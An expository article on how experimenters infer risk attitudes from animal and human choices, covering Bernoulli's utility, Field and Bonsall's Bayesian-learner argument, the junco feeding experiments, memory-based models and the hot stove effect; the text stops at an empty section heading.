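# Frame of reference in behavioural experiments: what risky choices show when the subject has its own beliefs and goals

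## What does a risk experiment measure, and what does it take for granted?

In the study of behaviour, a frame of reference (a term borrowed from physics) is the set of beliefs and aims from which someone looks at a choice. The experimenter's may differ from that of the subject, the person or animal who has to choose. Field and Bonsall (2020), in *Experimental subjects do not know what we think they know*, applied the idea to experiments that biologists, psychologists and economists have run hundreds of times to find out how their subjects feel about risk. They argued that a subject who is still learning what the options yield will seldom value them equally, as the experimenter does.

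In a risk experiment, the subject chooses, usually many times, between a safe option that always gives the same reward and a risky option whose reward varies. The experimenter gives both options the same average reward. Researchers usually conclude that the subject dislikes risk if it keeps choosing the safe option, and likes risk if it keeps choosing the risky one. Both conclusions rest on assumptions about what the subject knows and wants.

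### The equal-average design

*Recent advances in our understanding of risk-sensitive foraging preferences* (Bateson, 2002) illustrates the design with an animal that has two sources of food. The safe source always offers three seeds, and the risky one offers either none or six, with equal probability. The expected value of an option is its average payoff, with each outcome weighted by its probability, so the risky source has an expected value of ½ × 0 + ½ × 6 = 3 seeds, the same as the safe one. The sources differ in spread, which is usually measured by the variance, the average squared distance of the outcomes from their mean. The variance is zero for the safe source and ½ × (0 − 3)² + ½ × (6 − 3)² = 9 for the risky one.

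In this literature, risk means variability of that sort. Kacelnik and Bateson (1996), in *Risky Theories*, use the word only for variance, and warn that biologists sometimes also use it for the danger of meeting a predator. A subject is risk-averse if it prefers the safe option, risk-seeking (biologists mostly write "risk-prone") if it prefers the risky one, and risk-neutral if it has no preference. Since a subject can show any of these patterns for reasons unrelated to liking or disliking risk itself, it is safer to speak of apparent risk aversion and apparent risk seeking until the cause is clear.

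Both options have to give the same amount of food on average, or an animal might choose the risky one simply because it gives more. The outcomes also have to vary along a single scale. *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* (Houston and Rosenström, 2023) discusses an experiment in which dogs and wolves chose between a pellet of dry food and an option that produced either their favourite food or a stone. The wolves chose the gamble, but this does not show whether wolves prefer variable to fixed amounts of the same food.

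Experimenters offer the choice in several ways. Bees and birds may forage freely over artificial flowers or dishes whose colours mark the two options, while a starling in a laboratory box may peck at one of two illuminated keys. Some designs begin with forced trials, in which only one option is open, so that the animal experiences both before its choices count. The experimenter then records how often the subject takes each option, or adjusts the safe payoff until the subject has no preference. The safe payoff at that point is the certainty equivalent of the risky option.

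Most such experiments find a preference. Kacelnik and Bateson describe one in which bumblebees strongly preferred flowers that always held 0.1 microlitres of nectar to flowers that held 1 microlitre on a tenth of visits and nothing on the rest. Their review of 59 studies, covering 28 species, found that animals were mostly risk-averse or indifferent when the amount of food varied, and risk-prone when the delay before the food varied. The pattern for amounts is less clear in later experiments. Houston and Rosenström list reports of risk-prone choices between amounts in rats, pigeons, macaques, gorillas, orangutans and people, and conclude that there is still no simple general account that fits the evidence.

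### From a choice to a taste

The standard reading of a safe choice is nearly three hundred years old. In a letter of 21 May 1728, printed in the *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013), the Genevan mathematician Gabriel Cramer considered a game in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The player receives 1 coin if that happens on the first toss, 2 if on the second, 4 if on the third, and so on. The expected value is infinite, because each possible toss adds half a coin to it, but no sensible person would pay even 20 coins to play. Cramer's explanation was that mathematicians value money by its quantity, while sensible people value it by the use they can make of it. If the value of a sum grows as its square root, which Cramer did not claim was exactly right, the game is worth a little under 3 coins.

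Ten years later Daniel Bernoulli published a full theory along these lines, which appeared in English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954). One of his examples has the same structure as the seed experiment. A very poor man holds a lottery ticket that pays nothing or 20,000 ducats with equal chance. Its expected value is 10,000 ducats, but Bernoulli thought that the man would not be foolish to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be foolish to refuse to buy it at that price. He explained the difference by the ticket's utility, the value it has for the person who gets it, which depends on that person's circumstances even though the price is the same for everyone.

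Suppose a bird's utility is the square root of the number of seeds it gets. Three seeds for certain are worth √3, or about 1.73. The risky source is worth ½ × √0 + ½ × √6, or about 1.22. The bird should take the safe option, although both average three seeds. The first three seeds add 1.73 to its utility and the next three add only 0.72, so compared with the safe option, the bird loses more utility if the gamble fails than it gains if the gamble succeeds. Squaring 1.22 gives the certainty equivalent, 1.5 seeds, which is the certain amount that would be as good as the gamble. Economists call the average payoff minus the certainty equivalent the risk premium, which here is also 1.5 seeds.

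Any utility that, like the square root, rises ever more slowly with the payoff (a concave function) produces a preference for the safe option, and any utility that rises ever faster produces the opposite preference. Both results follow from Jensen's inequality. Experimenters reason in the other direction, inferring a concave utility from the safe choice and describing the subject as liking safety.

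That backward step introduces the assumptions. A certainty equivalent is a record of behaviour, and as Houston and Rosenström point out, an experimenter can find it without knowing the subject's utility function. To infer utility from "1.5 seeds", the experimenter also needs a probability for the six seeds, and will normally use the programmed one.

### Belief, goal and decision rule

Any choice depends on what the subject believes about the options, what it is trying to achieve, and the rule it uses to get from those beliefs and goals to an action. A change in any one of these can change the choice, even if the other two stay the same.

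Imagine a second bird that cares only about the average number of seeds, so six seeds are worth twice as much to it as three. After bad luck at the risky source, it believes the chance of finding six seeds there is one in four, so it values that source at ¼ × 6 = 1.5 seeds. Like the square-root bird, it will take the safe option, and it will become indifferent when the safe payoff falls to 1.5 seeds. This test cannot distinguish the two birds, even though one dislikes variance and the other is wrong about the odds.

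An unusual goal can mislead the experimenter just as badly. Bernoulli mentions a rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom. If he is offered a choice between 1,000 ducats for certain and an even chance of 2,000, he has good reason to gamble, since the certain 1,000 would leave him in prison. An experimenter who assumes the prisoner wants to maximize his average winnings will attribute the choice to a love of risk, though he may be cautious in everything else he does.

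The rule that turns an animal's ratings into choices can also vary. An animal might always take the option it rates higher, or only take it more often than the other. It might also ignore its ratings. Kacelnik and Bateson report that side preferences, where an animal keeps returning to one feeding station whatever it offers, are often a problem in these experiments. Or it might repeat a choice after a good outcome and drop it after a bad one. Researchers have seen this pattern in monkeys and often in people, and a subject that follows it may not be evaluating averages or variances at all.

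Daunizeau, den Ouden and colleagues (2010), in *Observing the Observer (I)*, make a similar distinction in their method for inferring how subjects decide under uncertainty. They separate a perceptual model, which describes how the subject's estimate of a hidden state changes, from a response model, which predicts what the subject will do given that estimate and its goals. The distinction matters because differences in beliefs can have the same effect on choices as differences in goals. *What is value* cites a theorem from statistics that any admissible decision rule (roughly, one that no alternative outperforms in every case) is optimal for at least one pair of prior beliefs and loss function, and possibly for others.

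The experimenter's frame consists of the payoffs and probabilities the experimenter set and the quantity the experimenter assumes the subject maximises. The subject's frame consists of its beliefs about the options and the quantity its own choices serve. The subject can only choose from within its own frame. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019), a paper on inferring an agent's assumptions from its actions, accordingly defines a rational agent as one that acts optimally by its own internal model of the task, which may differ from the actual task. By this definition, the second bird is rational even though it is mistaken.

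The experimenter can also be wrong, even about the payoffs. Some experimenters vary the amount of food by changing how long a bird may feed from a hopper, and Kacelnik and Bateson complain that they rarely check how much the bird eats. Pigeons do not always eat in proportion to feeding time, so two options with the same average feeding time may provide different average amounts of food.

### Paying subjects to share a goal

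Economists address doubt about the goal by paying subjects to pursue it. Vernon Smith set out the reasoning as induced value theory in *Experimental economics* (1976) and restated it in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory* (1980). Its basic condition, nonsatiation, is that people who can choose without cost between two alternatives that differ only in how much money they yield will always choose the one that yields more. If that holds, an experimenter can give value to otherwise worthless tokens by promising to redeem them for cash.

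Suppose the experimenter will pay a subject 10 dollars for a first token, 7 for a second and 4 for a third, and tokens cost 5 dollars each. The subject should buy two, because the third would lose a dollar. This is true however much the subject values a dollar, provided that more dollars are better than fewer, because in Smith's algebra the subject's utility for money cancels out of the condition for the best purchase.

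Thinking and bargaining take effort, and a subject may accept less money to avoid some of it. To counter this, Smith suggests making the reward large relative to the complexity of the task and paying a small commission on each trade. Subjects may also care what others earn, out of fairness or envy, so the experimenter tells each subject only his or her own payoffs. Smith concedes that the net value of an action to the subject remains indeterminate in principle, because nobody observes how much the effort or the others' earnings matter to that subject, but he thinks simple design choices deal with the problem in many experiments.

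Paying subjects controls less in a risk experiment than it seems to. Nonsatiation requires utility to rise with money but doesn't specify how fast. That is enough to predict choices between sure amounts. But a square-root utility and a squared one both rise with money, and they rank the safe and the risky option in opposite orders. Payment therefore doesn't fix the curvature of utility, which is appropriate because the experimenter hopes to measure it. Payment also doesn't fix what the subject believes, which is more of a problem.

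Smith's own market experiments suggest how much beliefs can matter even when the experimenter controls the pay. In two of them, buyers and sellers traded for cash profits over six or seven periods while the experimenter raised demand from one period to the next without telling anyone. The theory under test predicted that prices would rise but stay below the level that would clear the market. In the first three periods they mostly did. By the fifth period of one experiment and the sixth of the other, the average price was above that level. Smith thought that traders had seen prices rise and expected further increases, so sellers asked for more and buyers agreed. He inferred these expectations from the prices, but the cash incentives were in place throughout and cannot explain the change by themselves.

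In a later article, *Method in Experiment* (2002), Smith argues that any test of a hypothesis also relies on auxiliary hypotheses, such as that the payoffs are adequate and the instructions clear. If the result contradicts the main hypothesis, the error may be in that hypothesis or in any of the auxiliary ones. In a risk experiment, the auxiliary hypotheses include the assumption that the subject believes the odds the experimenter set.

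Biologists can't explain a payment scheme to an animal, so they have to assume a currency, the quantity that the animal's choices tend to maximise. They usually assume it is the long-run rate of food intake, and they give both options the same rate. Bateson notes that a preference then shows sensitivity to variance only if the animal is in fact maximising that rate.

### Odds that subjects hear and odds that they learn

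When the subjects are people, the obvious way to settle their beliefs about the odds is to state the odds. An experimenter can announce that a fair coin will decide between nothing and six pounds, and a person who understands and trusts the announcement starts with the experimenter's probabilities. The experimenter can instead let people learn the odds by trying the gamble, but people who learn this way do not always choose the same as people who are told.

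Houston and Rosenström state that non-human animals have to learn the properties of the options, and that an investigation of their attitude to risk assumes they have done so. Animals can learn these properties only by trying the options. Some experimenters have come close to telling an animal the odds. In a 2016 study by Heilbronner and Hayden, rhesus monkeys saw visual cues that indicated the probability of a large reward, but a monkey has to learn what a cue means before it can read any odds from it.

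When a subject learns by trying the options, what it knows also depends on what it chooses. A bird that stops visiting the risky source learns nothing more about it, unless the experimenter shows the bird what it would have received there. A person who has read the odds knows them for every option, including any she never picks.

### Where the two frames come apart

A bird in the seed experiment may look risk-averse only because it has a false belief about the risky source. If five of its first eight visits there were empty, it has seen an average of 2.25 seeds per visit, and going by that experience, the safe source gives more seeds. If the bird then stops visiting the risky source, it misses the later six-seed visits that would correct its belief.

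Curiosity has the opposite effect. A bird that already knows the safe source well may visit the risky one to learn more about it, giving up a little food now for knowledge it can use later. The experimenter would count those visits as risk seeking. A bird with accurate beliefs and nothing left to learn may still have a goal other than maximising the average number of seeds, such as getting enough food to last until morning, which three seeds a visit may or may not supply.

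## Does a learning subject agree that the two options are worth the same?

A bird that finds the risky source empty on five of its first eight visits has been unlucky. But Field and Bonsall claim that even a subject with ordinary luck, reasoning perfectly from what it has seen, will seldom value the two options equally. *Risk evaluation and behaviour* (2018), an earlier version of their paper, claimed that it would never do so in finite time. The algebra behind that claim contains a mistake, which Field and Bonsall corrected in the published version of 2020, changing "never" to "rarely".

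### A subject that keeps count

The subject in their model does not know the probability that the risky option gives the larger of its two payoffs. Before the first trial, it has a spread of beliefs about that probability, called its prior. It revises these beliefs using Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs on new evidence, and the revised beliefs are called its posterior. Field and Bonsall ask only what the subject would believe about the two averages, and assume nothing about what it wants.

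For the prior they use the Beta distribution, a family of curves over the probabilities from 0 to 1. Two positive numbers, α and β, fix the shape of the curve, and they work like outcomes that the subject imagines it has already seen: α large payoffs and β small ones. If both are 1, the prior is uniform, which means that the subject begins by considering every probability equally likely. Suppose that the large payoff then comes s times in n trials. The mean of the posterior, which serves as the subject's estimate of the probability, is the share of large payoffs among all outcomes, real and imagined:

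(α + s) / (α + β + n)

A subject with a uniform prior that has seen 7 large payoffs in 16 trials therefore puts the probability at 8/18, or about 0.44. With more trials, the imagined outcomes count for less, and the estimate approaches the true probability. With unlimited trials, the subject would share the experimenter's view of both options.

The model treats the safe option in the same way. The experimenter knows that it always pays an amount c, but the subject allows for the possibility that it will sometimes pay nothing. After n payoffs in n trials, the subject puts the probability of another payoff at (α + n) / (α + β + n), which is a little less than 1, and values the option at c times that. It values the risky option, which pays either a or b, by weighting a and b with their estimated probabilities. The two values have the same denominator, so they are equal if

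c(α + n) = a(α + s) + b(β + n − s)

If a risky option pays 3 or 1 with equal chance, a safe option always pays 2, the prior is uniform and the subject has tried each option 16 times, the left side is 2 × 17 = 34. The right side is 3(1 + s) + (17 − s) = 20 + 2s, which equals 34 when s is 7. A subject that has seen the large payoff 7 times therefore values both options at 34/18, or about 1.89, so it agrees with the experimenter that they are equal but underrates both. A subject that has seen 8 large payoffs, the expected number, values the risky option at 2 and the safe one at about 1.89.

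### Why "never" became "rarely"

The subject that saw 7 large payoffs is a counterexample to the preprint. There, Field and Bonsall replaced c with its definition, pa + (1 − p)b, where p is the true probability of the large payoff. They then gathered the terms in a and the terms in b:

[p − (α + s)/(α + n)] a + [1 − p − (β + n − s)/(α + n)] b = 0

They concluded that each bracket must be zero because a and b are both positive. Both brackets are zero only if β is zero, in which case the subject had no doubts to begin with, or if the number of trials is unlimited. But the sum can also be zero when one term is positive and the other is negative. In the example, the brackets are 1/34 and −3/34, and multiplying them by the payoffs of 3 and 1 gives 3/34 and −3/34.

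The published paper includes this possibility. With a uniform prior and even odds, its condition for equality works out as

s = (n − 1)/2 − b/(a − b)

The number of large payoffs has to be a whole number, so for many sets of payoffs no sample of a given size makes the two options exactly equal for the subject. If the risky option pays 7 or 1 and the safe one pays 4, a subject with 16 trials would have to see the large payoff seven and a third times. If the risky option pays 3 or 1 and the safe one pays 2, only one of the seventeen possible counts makes them equal. "Rarely" therefore fairly describes how often exact equality occurs.

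Exact equality is a strict standard, though. If a subject always takes the option it rates higher, it will choose an option rated 2 over one rated 1.89 every time. If it takes the higher-rated option only somewhat more often, the same difference will hardly show in its choices. Field and Bonsall leave the decision rule open, so their result describes what the subject believes, not how strong a preference would follow.

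They add that even if the averages seem equal, the subject may misjudge the spread. For some payoffs this error is very large. Suppose the risky option pays 11 or 9, the safe one pays 10, and the subject happens to get 11 from the risky option in only 3 of 16 trials. It values both options at about 9.44. But it also thinks there is a one in 18 chance that the safe option will pay nothing. By their formula, the subject therefore assigns the safe option a variance of 5.25 and the risky one a variance of 0.69. A subject that disliked variance would then choose the risky option, and the experimenter would record a preference for risk. Fewer than one subject in a hundred would draw that sample, but the example supports their warning.

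### What the juncos could have believed

Field and Bonsall apply the model to one of the best-known experiments in the field. Caraco and colleagues offered yellow-eyed juncos, a small American songbird, a choice of two feeding stations. In their 1990 version, one station gave four millet seeds on every visit and the other gave one or seven with equal chance. Kacelnik and Bateson report that the birds took the variable station on 60% of choices at 1°C and on 37% at 19°C. Biologists have usually explained the shift by the bird's need to collect enough food to survive a cold night.

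Each day began with 16 forced trials. Field and Bonsall calculate what a junco with a uniform prior would believe afterwards, assuming 16 trials of each option and 8 large payoffs from the variable one. It would value the variable station at (9a + 9b)/18, which is the average of a and b and so equals c. It would value the constant station at 17c/18. If the average payoff is four seeds, the estimates are 4 seeds for the variable station and about 3.78 for the constant one.

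The gap should be wider than that. According to Kacelnik and Bateson, only half of the 16 forced trials were at the variable station, so a bird had 8 trials at each station on the first day. The constant station would then be worth 9c/10, or 3.6 seeds, and the variable one would still be worth 4.

The error favours the risky option with either number of trials, so it cannot explain why the juncos preferred the constant station in the warm. The calculation does not depend on temperature, so a bird would make the same error at 1°C as at 19°C, and the error alone cannot explain the shift. At most, it might have raised the share of risky choices in both conditions, in which case the birds were more cautious in the warm than their recorded choices suggest.

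Field and Bonsall advise experimenters to reduce the discrepancy by running more trials and choosing the payoffs with care. More trials help, but the choice of payoffs helps less than they imply, at least in a design with even odds, where equal averages require a + b to equal 2c. The gap after 16 trials is then c/18 whatever a and b are. Halving every payoff halves the gap, but the gap remains the same fraction of the meal.

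### The dish that might be empty

The gap in the junco calculation comes from the model bird's prior. Before its first visit, a bird with a uniform prior gives each outcome of an option an even chance. In the example with rewards of 3, 1 and 2, it expects the risky option to yield 3 or 1, which averages 2, and the safe option to yield 2 or nothing, which averages 1. It therefore starts out valuing the risky option twice as highly. After 16 trials, its estimate rests on 18 outcomes, 2 of which are imagined ones from the prior, so a ninth of the original gap remains.

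It is hard to see why a real bird would begin like this. It might well suspect that an unfamiliar dish is sometimes empty, but it should then suspect both dishes, since it cannot know in advance which one the experimenter made safe. The model bird suspects only the safe dish, and it also knows before its first visit exactly which amounts each dish can hold.

Suppose instead that the bird has the same prior for both dishes. It thinks that either may hold 1, 2 or 3 seeds, and for each dish it starts with one imagined visit for each amount. (The corresponding prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes.) These three imagined visits yield 6 seeds. Sixteen real visits to the safe dish add 32 seeds, making 38 seeds in 19 visits, an average of 2. Sixteen visits to the risky dish, half yielding 3 seeds and half yielding 1, also add 32 seeds and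 give the same average, so the bird values the dishes equally.

If the bird also allows for an empty dish, it starts with a fourth imagined visit, which yields nothing. Its estimate is then 38/20, or 1.9, for both dishes, so it underrates them by the same amount. With a prior of this sort, the estimate is the average over all visits, real and imagined. Two options will always get the same estimate if the bird has visited them equally often and they have yielded the same on average, however much the yield of one of them varies.

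So Field and Bonsall's claim that a perfectly representative sample leaves the options unequal depends on giving the subject different expectations about each option. The size of the gap also depends on the prior. They mention the Jeffreys prior, with α and β both ½, as another neutral choice. If the junco had started with that prior, the gap after 16 trials of each option would have been c/34 instead of c/18.

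### Luck in the training trials

Sampling error gives their conclusion firmer support. If chance decides each payoff, most subjects will not see a representative sample. With even odds and 16 trials, 12,870 of the 65,536 equally likely sequences of large and small payoffs contain exactly 8 large ones, so only 19.6% of subjects would see the average that the experimenter has in mind.

The table gives the estimates for the most common samples when the risky option yields 3 or 1 and the safe option yields 2. A subject with separate priors expects the outcomes that Field and Bonsall assume, while one with a shared prior thinks either option may yield 1, 2 or 3.

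| Large payoffs in 16 trials | Share of subjects | Value of risky option, separate priors (safe: 1.89) | Value of risky option, shared prior (safe: 2.00) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12.2% | 1.78 | 1.79 |
| 7 | 17.5% | 1.89 | 1.89 |
| 8 | 19.6% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 17.5% | 2.11 | 2.11 |
| 10 | 12.2% | 2.22 | 2.21 |

The two priors give nearly the same value for the risky option but different values for the safe one. With separate priors, about 60% of subjects would rate the risky option higher and 23% would rate the safe one higher. With a shared prior, 40% would rate the risky option higher, 40% would rate the safe one higher, and the remaining 20% would rate them equally.

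Some of these errors are large enough to matter. In the seed experiment, where the risky source holds six seeds or none, nearly 23% of birds would find food on 6 or fewer of their 16 visits to it. Those birds would average at most 2.25 seeds per visit, compared with 3 at the safe source. Longer training makes large errors less common, but it makes an exact match even rarer. Only 8% of subjects would see exactly 50 large payoffs in 100 trials.

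With even odds and a shared prior, though, as many subjects will overrate the risky option as underrate it. Luck in training could explain why birds in the same experiment differ from one another, but not why most of a group prefers the safe option. When the odds are uneven, overrating and underrating are less balanced. Bumblebees whose variable flowers held nectar on a tenth of visits had a 35% chance of finding the first ten empty, and a bee with that experience had no reason to think these flowers ever held nectar.

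House sparrows searching for seeds in groups seem to learn from this kind of luck. *The role of beginner's luck in learning to prefer risky patches* (2013) reports that a sparrow's preference for variable or constant wells depended on its own success in searching, rather than on the food it got by joining other birds or picking up exposed seeds. Many sparrows learned to avoid the variable wells, although they were profitable.

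An experimenter can remove this source of error by fixing the number of large and small payoffs in advance. Kacelnik and Bateson note that experimenters often do this, and Field and Bonsall assume it for the juncos. The bird then sees a representative sample but cannot know that the sample is representative.

### How many trials does an animal need?

Kacelnik and Bateson had already asked, more than twenty years before Field and Bonsall, how much the juncos could have known. They worked out how many visits to the variable option it would take to estimate its probabilities from experience. If p is the probability of one of two outcomes, the number of trials needed to come within a distance d of it with 95% confidence is roughly

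n = (1.96/d)² × p(1 − p)

For even odds and a margin of 0.1, this comes to 96 trials, and the animal has to remember all of them. A margin of 0.05 would take about 384 trials.

The juncos had 40 trials a day for three days. A bird that chose the constant station whenever it was free to choose would have visited the variable one only 24 times, or eight times a day. Many of the birds behaved much the same on all three days, which suggests to Kacelnik and Bateson that their preferences had settled after only eight visits to the variable station. They conclude that the birds cannot have had a confident estimate of what that station offered.

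Field and Bonsall rightly object that this calculation uses a normal approximation, which works badly in small samples. For ten trials, Kacelnik and Bateson give 47% as the confidence that the observed proportion lies within 0.1 of the true one. Counting the possible sequences for even odds gives 66%, because 4, 5 and 6 large payoffs all fall inside the margin. At 96 trials the two methods agree closely. But even by the exact count, eight random visits are too few for the juncos to estimate the odds reliably, because only an even split comes within 0.1 of the true probability, and the chance of that is 27%.

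A subject that cares only about the average can act on its best estimate of the odds, so being unsure about them need not affect its choices. It may well affect the choices of a subject with another goal. Kacelnik and Bateson cite a theoretical model by McNamara in which uncertainty about the probabilities generally makes risky choices less likely, so an animal might look averse to risk because it does not yet know the probabilities. They wanted experimenters to show what an animal knows separately from what it prefers. Kacelnik has since gone further, arguing that the early junco experiments should never have been expected to support the theory, mostly because it relied on the implausible assumption that the birds knew all the probabilities. He wants realistic models of learning in its place.

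### Do animals learn in a Bayesian way?

Field and Bonsall admit that real animals may not follow Bayes' rule exactly. They expect natural selection to have given animals rules of thumb that approximate it, since the Bayesian answer is the best available from the same information. Valone (2024), in *Probabilistic inference and Bayesian‐like estimation in animals*, reviewed the evidence that animals combine what they already expect with what they find.

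Much of the evidence comes from animals feeding in patches, such as trays of sand with seeds mixed in, where food becomes harder to find as the animal eats. The researcher sets out a rich tray and a poor one close together and measures how much food the animal leaves in each. An animal that knew the contents of both would leave the same amount in each. One that spent the same time in every tray would leave more in the rich one, with the ratio between the trays unchanged. One that judged each tray only by its average harvest there would leave less in the rich one. A Bayesian forager searches the rich tray for longer but still leaves more food in it, because its prior pulls its estimate of any tray towards the typical tray. Valone counted four bird species and five mammal species that have shown this last pattern, including red knots, kangaroo rats and chimpanzees.

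One of these experiments shows how long an animal may take to adopt the experimenter's frame of reference. Vásquez and colleagues gave 24 wild-caught degus, a South American rodent, two trays of food a day for 21 days. One tray always started with 12 grams and the other with 8, in the same places each day. For the first four days the degus put equal effort into both trays. From day 5 to day 16 they behaved like Bayesian foragers, and only from day 17 did they leave equal amounts in the two trays. The degus therefore needed more than two weeks to master a difference that never changed, while the juncos had three days with a station whose payoff varied from visit to visit.

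Other researchers have changed the prior by training animals in different surroundings. Lima let wild downy woodpeckers feed at artificial patches with 24 covered holes. Half of the patches were empty, and the others had food in all, half or a quarter of their holes, depending on the bird's training. A bird that knew this would save the most time by leaving an empty patch after checking 1, 3 or 6 holes respectively, and the woodpeckers left after about 1, 4 and 6. Biernaskie and colleagues trained bumblebees on patches of 12 artificial flowers. Where every patch held five rewards, the bees became more likely to leave with each reward they found. Where half the patches held one reward and half held nine, the bees were least likely to leave just after the second reward, which meant that seven more remained.

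The results are less consistent when there is more to learn. Valone's own hummingbirds fed from patches of 12 flowers, and a bird that knew the possible numbers of rewards should have tolerated fewer empty flowers as it found more full ones. Six of the seven birds trained on two kinds of patch did this, four of them significantly. Among birds trained on eight kinds, two did it significantly and three showed the reverse.

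Valone concedes that the hummingbird and bumblebee studies did not test other ways of using information, so a simpler rule might produce the same behaviour. He also describes a theoretical model by Higginson and colleagues in which a small bird uses only its fat reserves to decide how hard to forage. This bird survives the winter almost as often as one that uses Bayes' rule, unless conditions change quickly. The argument about risk experiments does not depend heavily on the exact rule, because luck will affect what any animal learns from a limited number of visits, whether or not it has anything like a prior.

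Part of Valone's case is weaker if Field and Bonsall are right. In risk experiments, many species prefer one of two options with the same average. Valone takes this as evidence that animals register variance, which he considers a building block of Bayesian estimation. But an animal that had misjudged the averages would also show a preference, without needing to register variance.

Tests that don't require animals to learn by trial give better evidence that some of them can handle probabilities. Rakoczy and colleagues showed great apes two jars, each containing a mix of a food they liked and one they liked less. An experimenter drew an item from each jar, kept both items hidden, and let the ape choose between them. When the first jar held 12 preferred items and 3 others, and the second held 100 preferred items and 400 others, apes of all four species tended to choose the item from the first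 jar. They did so from the first trial, so they were judging the proportions by eye.

### Amounts in memory

A subject that has learned both averages correctly may still choose one option more often because of the way it remembers amounts. By Weber's law, the smallest difference an observer can detect between two quantities is proportional to their size, so it is easier to tell one seed from two than eleven from twelve. Field and Bonsall treat this separately from their own argument, because a subject with perfect perception would still have to learn the odds from a limited sample. Longer training also reduces errors about the odds, but not those that follow Weber's law.

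Kacelnik and Bateson describe two experiments with starlings that found errors of this kind in memory. In one, food arrived at regular intervals until the supply stopped, which a bird could notice only because the next item was late. When the usual interval was longer, the birds waited longer before giving up, and the spread of their waiting times grew in proportion. In the other, a bird chose between a fixed amount of food and an adjustable amount, which rose whenever the bird chose the fixed one and fell whenever it chose the adjustable one. The adjustable amount fluctuated more when the fixed amount was larger, as it would if the birds remembered large amounts less precisely.

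Reboreda and Kacelnik based a model of risky choice on such memories. In the model, the bird remembers an amount as a bell-shaped spread around the true value, with a standard deviation proportional to that value. A source that always gives four seeds leaves a symmetrical memory centred on four. A source that gives one or seven leaves a narrow peak at one and a low, wide hump around seven. To choose, the bird draws one value from each memory and takes the source with the larger value.

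Both memories average four seeds, yet the bird chooses the constant source more often. A value drawn from the variable source's narrow peak at one is nearly always lower than the value drawn for the constant source, while a value drawn from its wide hump around seven is usually higher, but less reliably so. If the standard deviation is 30% of the amount, a figure chosen here for illustration, the variable source has the higher value in 0.8% of the comparisons that use the peak and 89% of those that use the hump, so the bird would choose it 45% of the time. An experimenter would record mild risk aversion, even though the bird is indifferent to variance and its memories are correct on average.

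For delays, the same memories have the opposite effect, because the bird now takes the source with the smaller value. The model therefore predicts that animals will avoid variable amounts and seek variable delays, which is the general pattern Kacelnik and Bateson found in their review. They considered the model the only general explanation of that contrast available at the time.

The model doesn't fit everything they found. In their own work with starlings, the birds' aversion to variable amounts showed in how quickly they responded and how often they pecked, but not in which option they chose. For delays of 5 or 15 seconds, the model predicts that a bird will be indifferent between the variable option and a fixed delay equal to their geometric mean, about 8.7 seconds. Later experiments put the indifference point near the harmonic mean, which for these delays is 7.5 seconds. The model also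 cannot explain why juncos switch from preferring the safe option to preferring the risky one in the cold.

More recent results are evidence against the model as a general explanation. In 17 of the risk-prone results that Houston and Rosenström list, the risky option gave one of two equally likely amounts and the safe option gave their average. The model predicts a preference for the safe option in all of these experiments.

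## How can learning from one's own choices produce apparent risk aversion?

If the odds are even and subjects start with the same expectations of both options, luck in training makes as many subjects overestimate the risky option as underestimate it. This holds only while the experimenter decides how often subjects visit each option. A subject that chooses for itself keeps visiting an option that has pleased it, which corrects any overestimate, but stops visiting one that has disappointed it, so any underestimate remains. As a result, a group of subjects with no preference for safety can end up mostly choosing the safe option.

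### A learner that gives up early

Suppose a risk-neutral learner chooses repeatedly between a safe option, which it knows always pays 0, and a risky one, which pays +1 or −1 with equal probability. It tries the risky option first and keeps choosing it as long as its average payoff from that option is at least 0.

Half of all learners lose on the first draw. Their average is −1, so they switch to the safe option, where they learn nothing more about the risky one and keep believing that it pays −1. The other half win, and their average of +1 is just as wrong, but they keep drawing and the error shrinks. Some of them also switch once their losses exceed their wins. An eighth of all learners do so after the third draw and a sixteenth after the fifth.

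When n is even, the share of learners who never have more losses than wins during n draws is the number of ways to arrange n/2 wins among n draws, divided by 2ⁿ. For ten draws this is 252/1,024, so 24.6% of learners still choose the risky option. After a hundred draws, about 8% do. The option's true average payoff is 0, but after ten draws the learners who have left estimate it at −0.75 on average, while those who have stayed estimate it at 0.31.

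These learners lose nothing on average by leaving the risky option, because the two options have the same expected payoff. If a win paid 1.5, the risky option would be worth an average of 0.25 per draw, so leaving would lower their expected payoff. Half of them would still lose on the first draw and leave for good.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, not even a cold one. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a later review of the research, gives the example of someone who has a poor first meal at a restaurant, does not go back, and so never learns whether that meal was unusually bad.

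### From simulations to an optimal learner

In 1996, a few years before the idea that learning could produce attitudes to risk had a name, James March simulated three kinds of learning model that were popular in psychology. His simulated learners mostly came to avoid risk when the payoffs were gains, and could come to seek it when the payoffs were losses. Psychologists already knew this pattern in people from prospect theory, which explains it by how people value gains and losses, but March's learners had no such values built in.

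Burgos (2002), in *Learning to deal with risk*, ran similar simulations with two other learning models, again using options with the same average but different spreads. On average, the learners became risk-averse. The bias was stronger for gains than for losses, and much stronger when one of the options was certain. The bias is plausibly weaker for losses because a safe option that always produces a loss also discourages the learner from choosing it again, which leads the learner back to the risky one.

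*Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (Denrell, 2007) shows formally that a risk-neutral learner may come to prefer a sure payoff to an uncertain one with the same average and a symmetric distribution, even if it follows the optimal policy for learning. A learner that doesn't try the risky option again is therefore not necessarily bad at learning.

If the learner from the example has ten choices and a uniform prior for the chance that the risky option pays +1, working backwards from the last choice gives its best policy. After a loss on the first draw, it puts the chance of a win at one in three, so a second draw would lose it a third of a point on average. A win on that draw would make further draws worthwhile, but that possibility adds only 0.26 points on average, so the learner should leave. The same calculation at every later stage gives the rule used above, which is to leave as soon as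 losses exceed wins. If the true chance of a win is one half, only 24.6% of optimal learners will take the risky option on their tenth choice.

The policy is optimal across all the gambles the learner thought it might meet. Many of those are bad, and leaving them early saves money. But the experimenter chose a gamble exactly as good as the safe option, so only bad luck makes the learner leave. If it had many more choices ahead, trying the gamble again after a first loss would be worth the cost for the information gained, so the optimal learner would tolerate more bad luck. It would still leave eventually if the bad luck lasted, and would then have no reason to return.

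### Skewed payoffs

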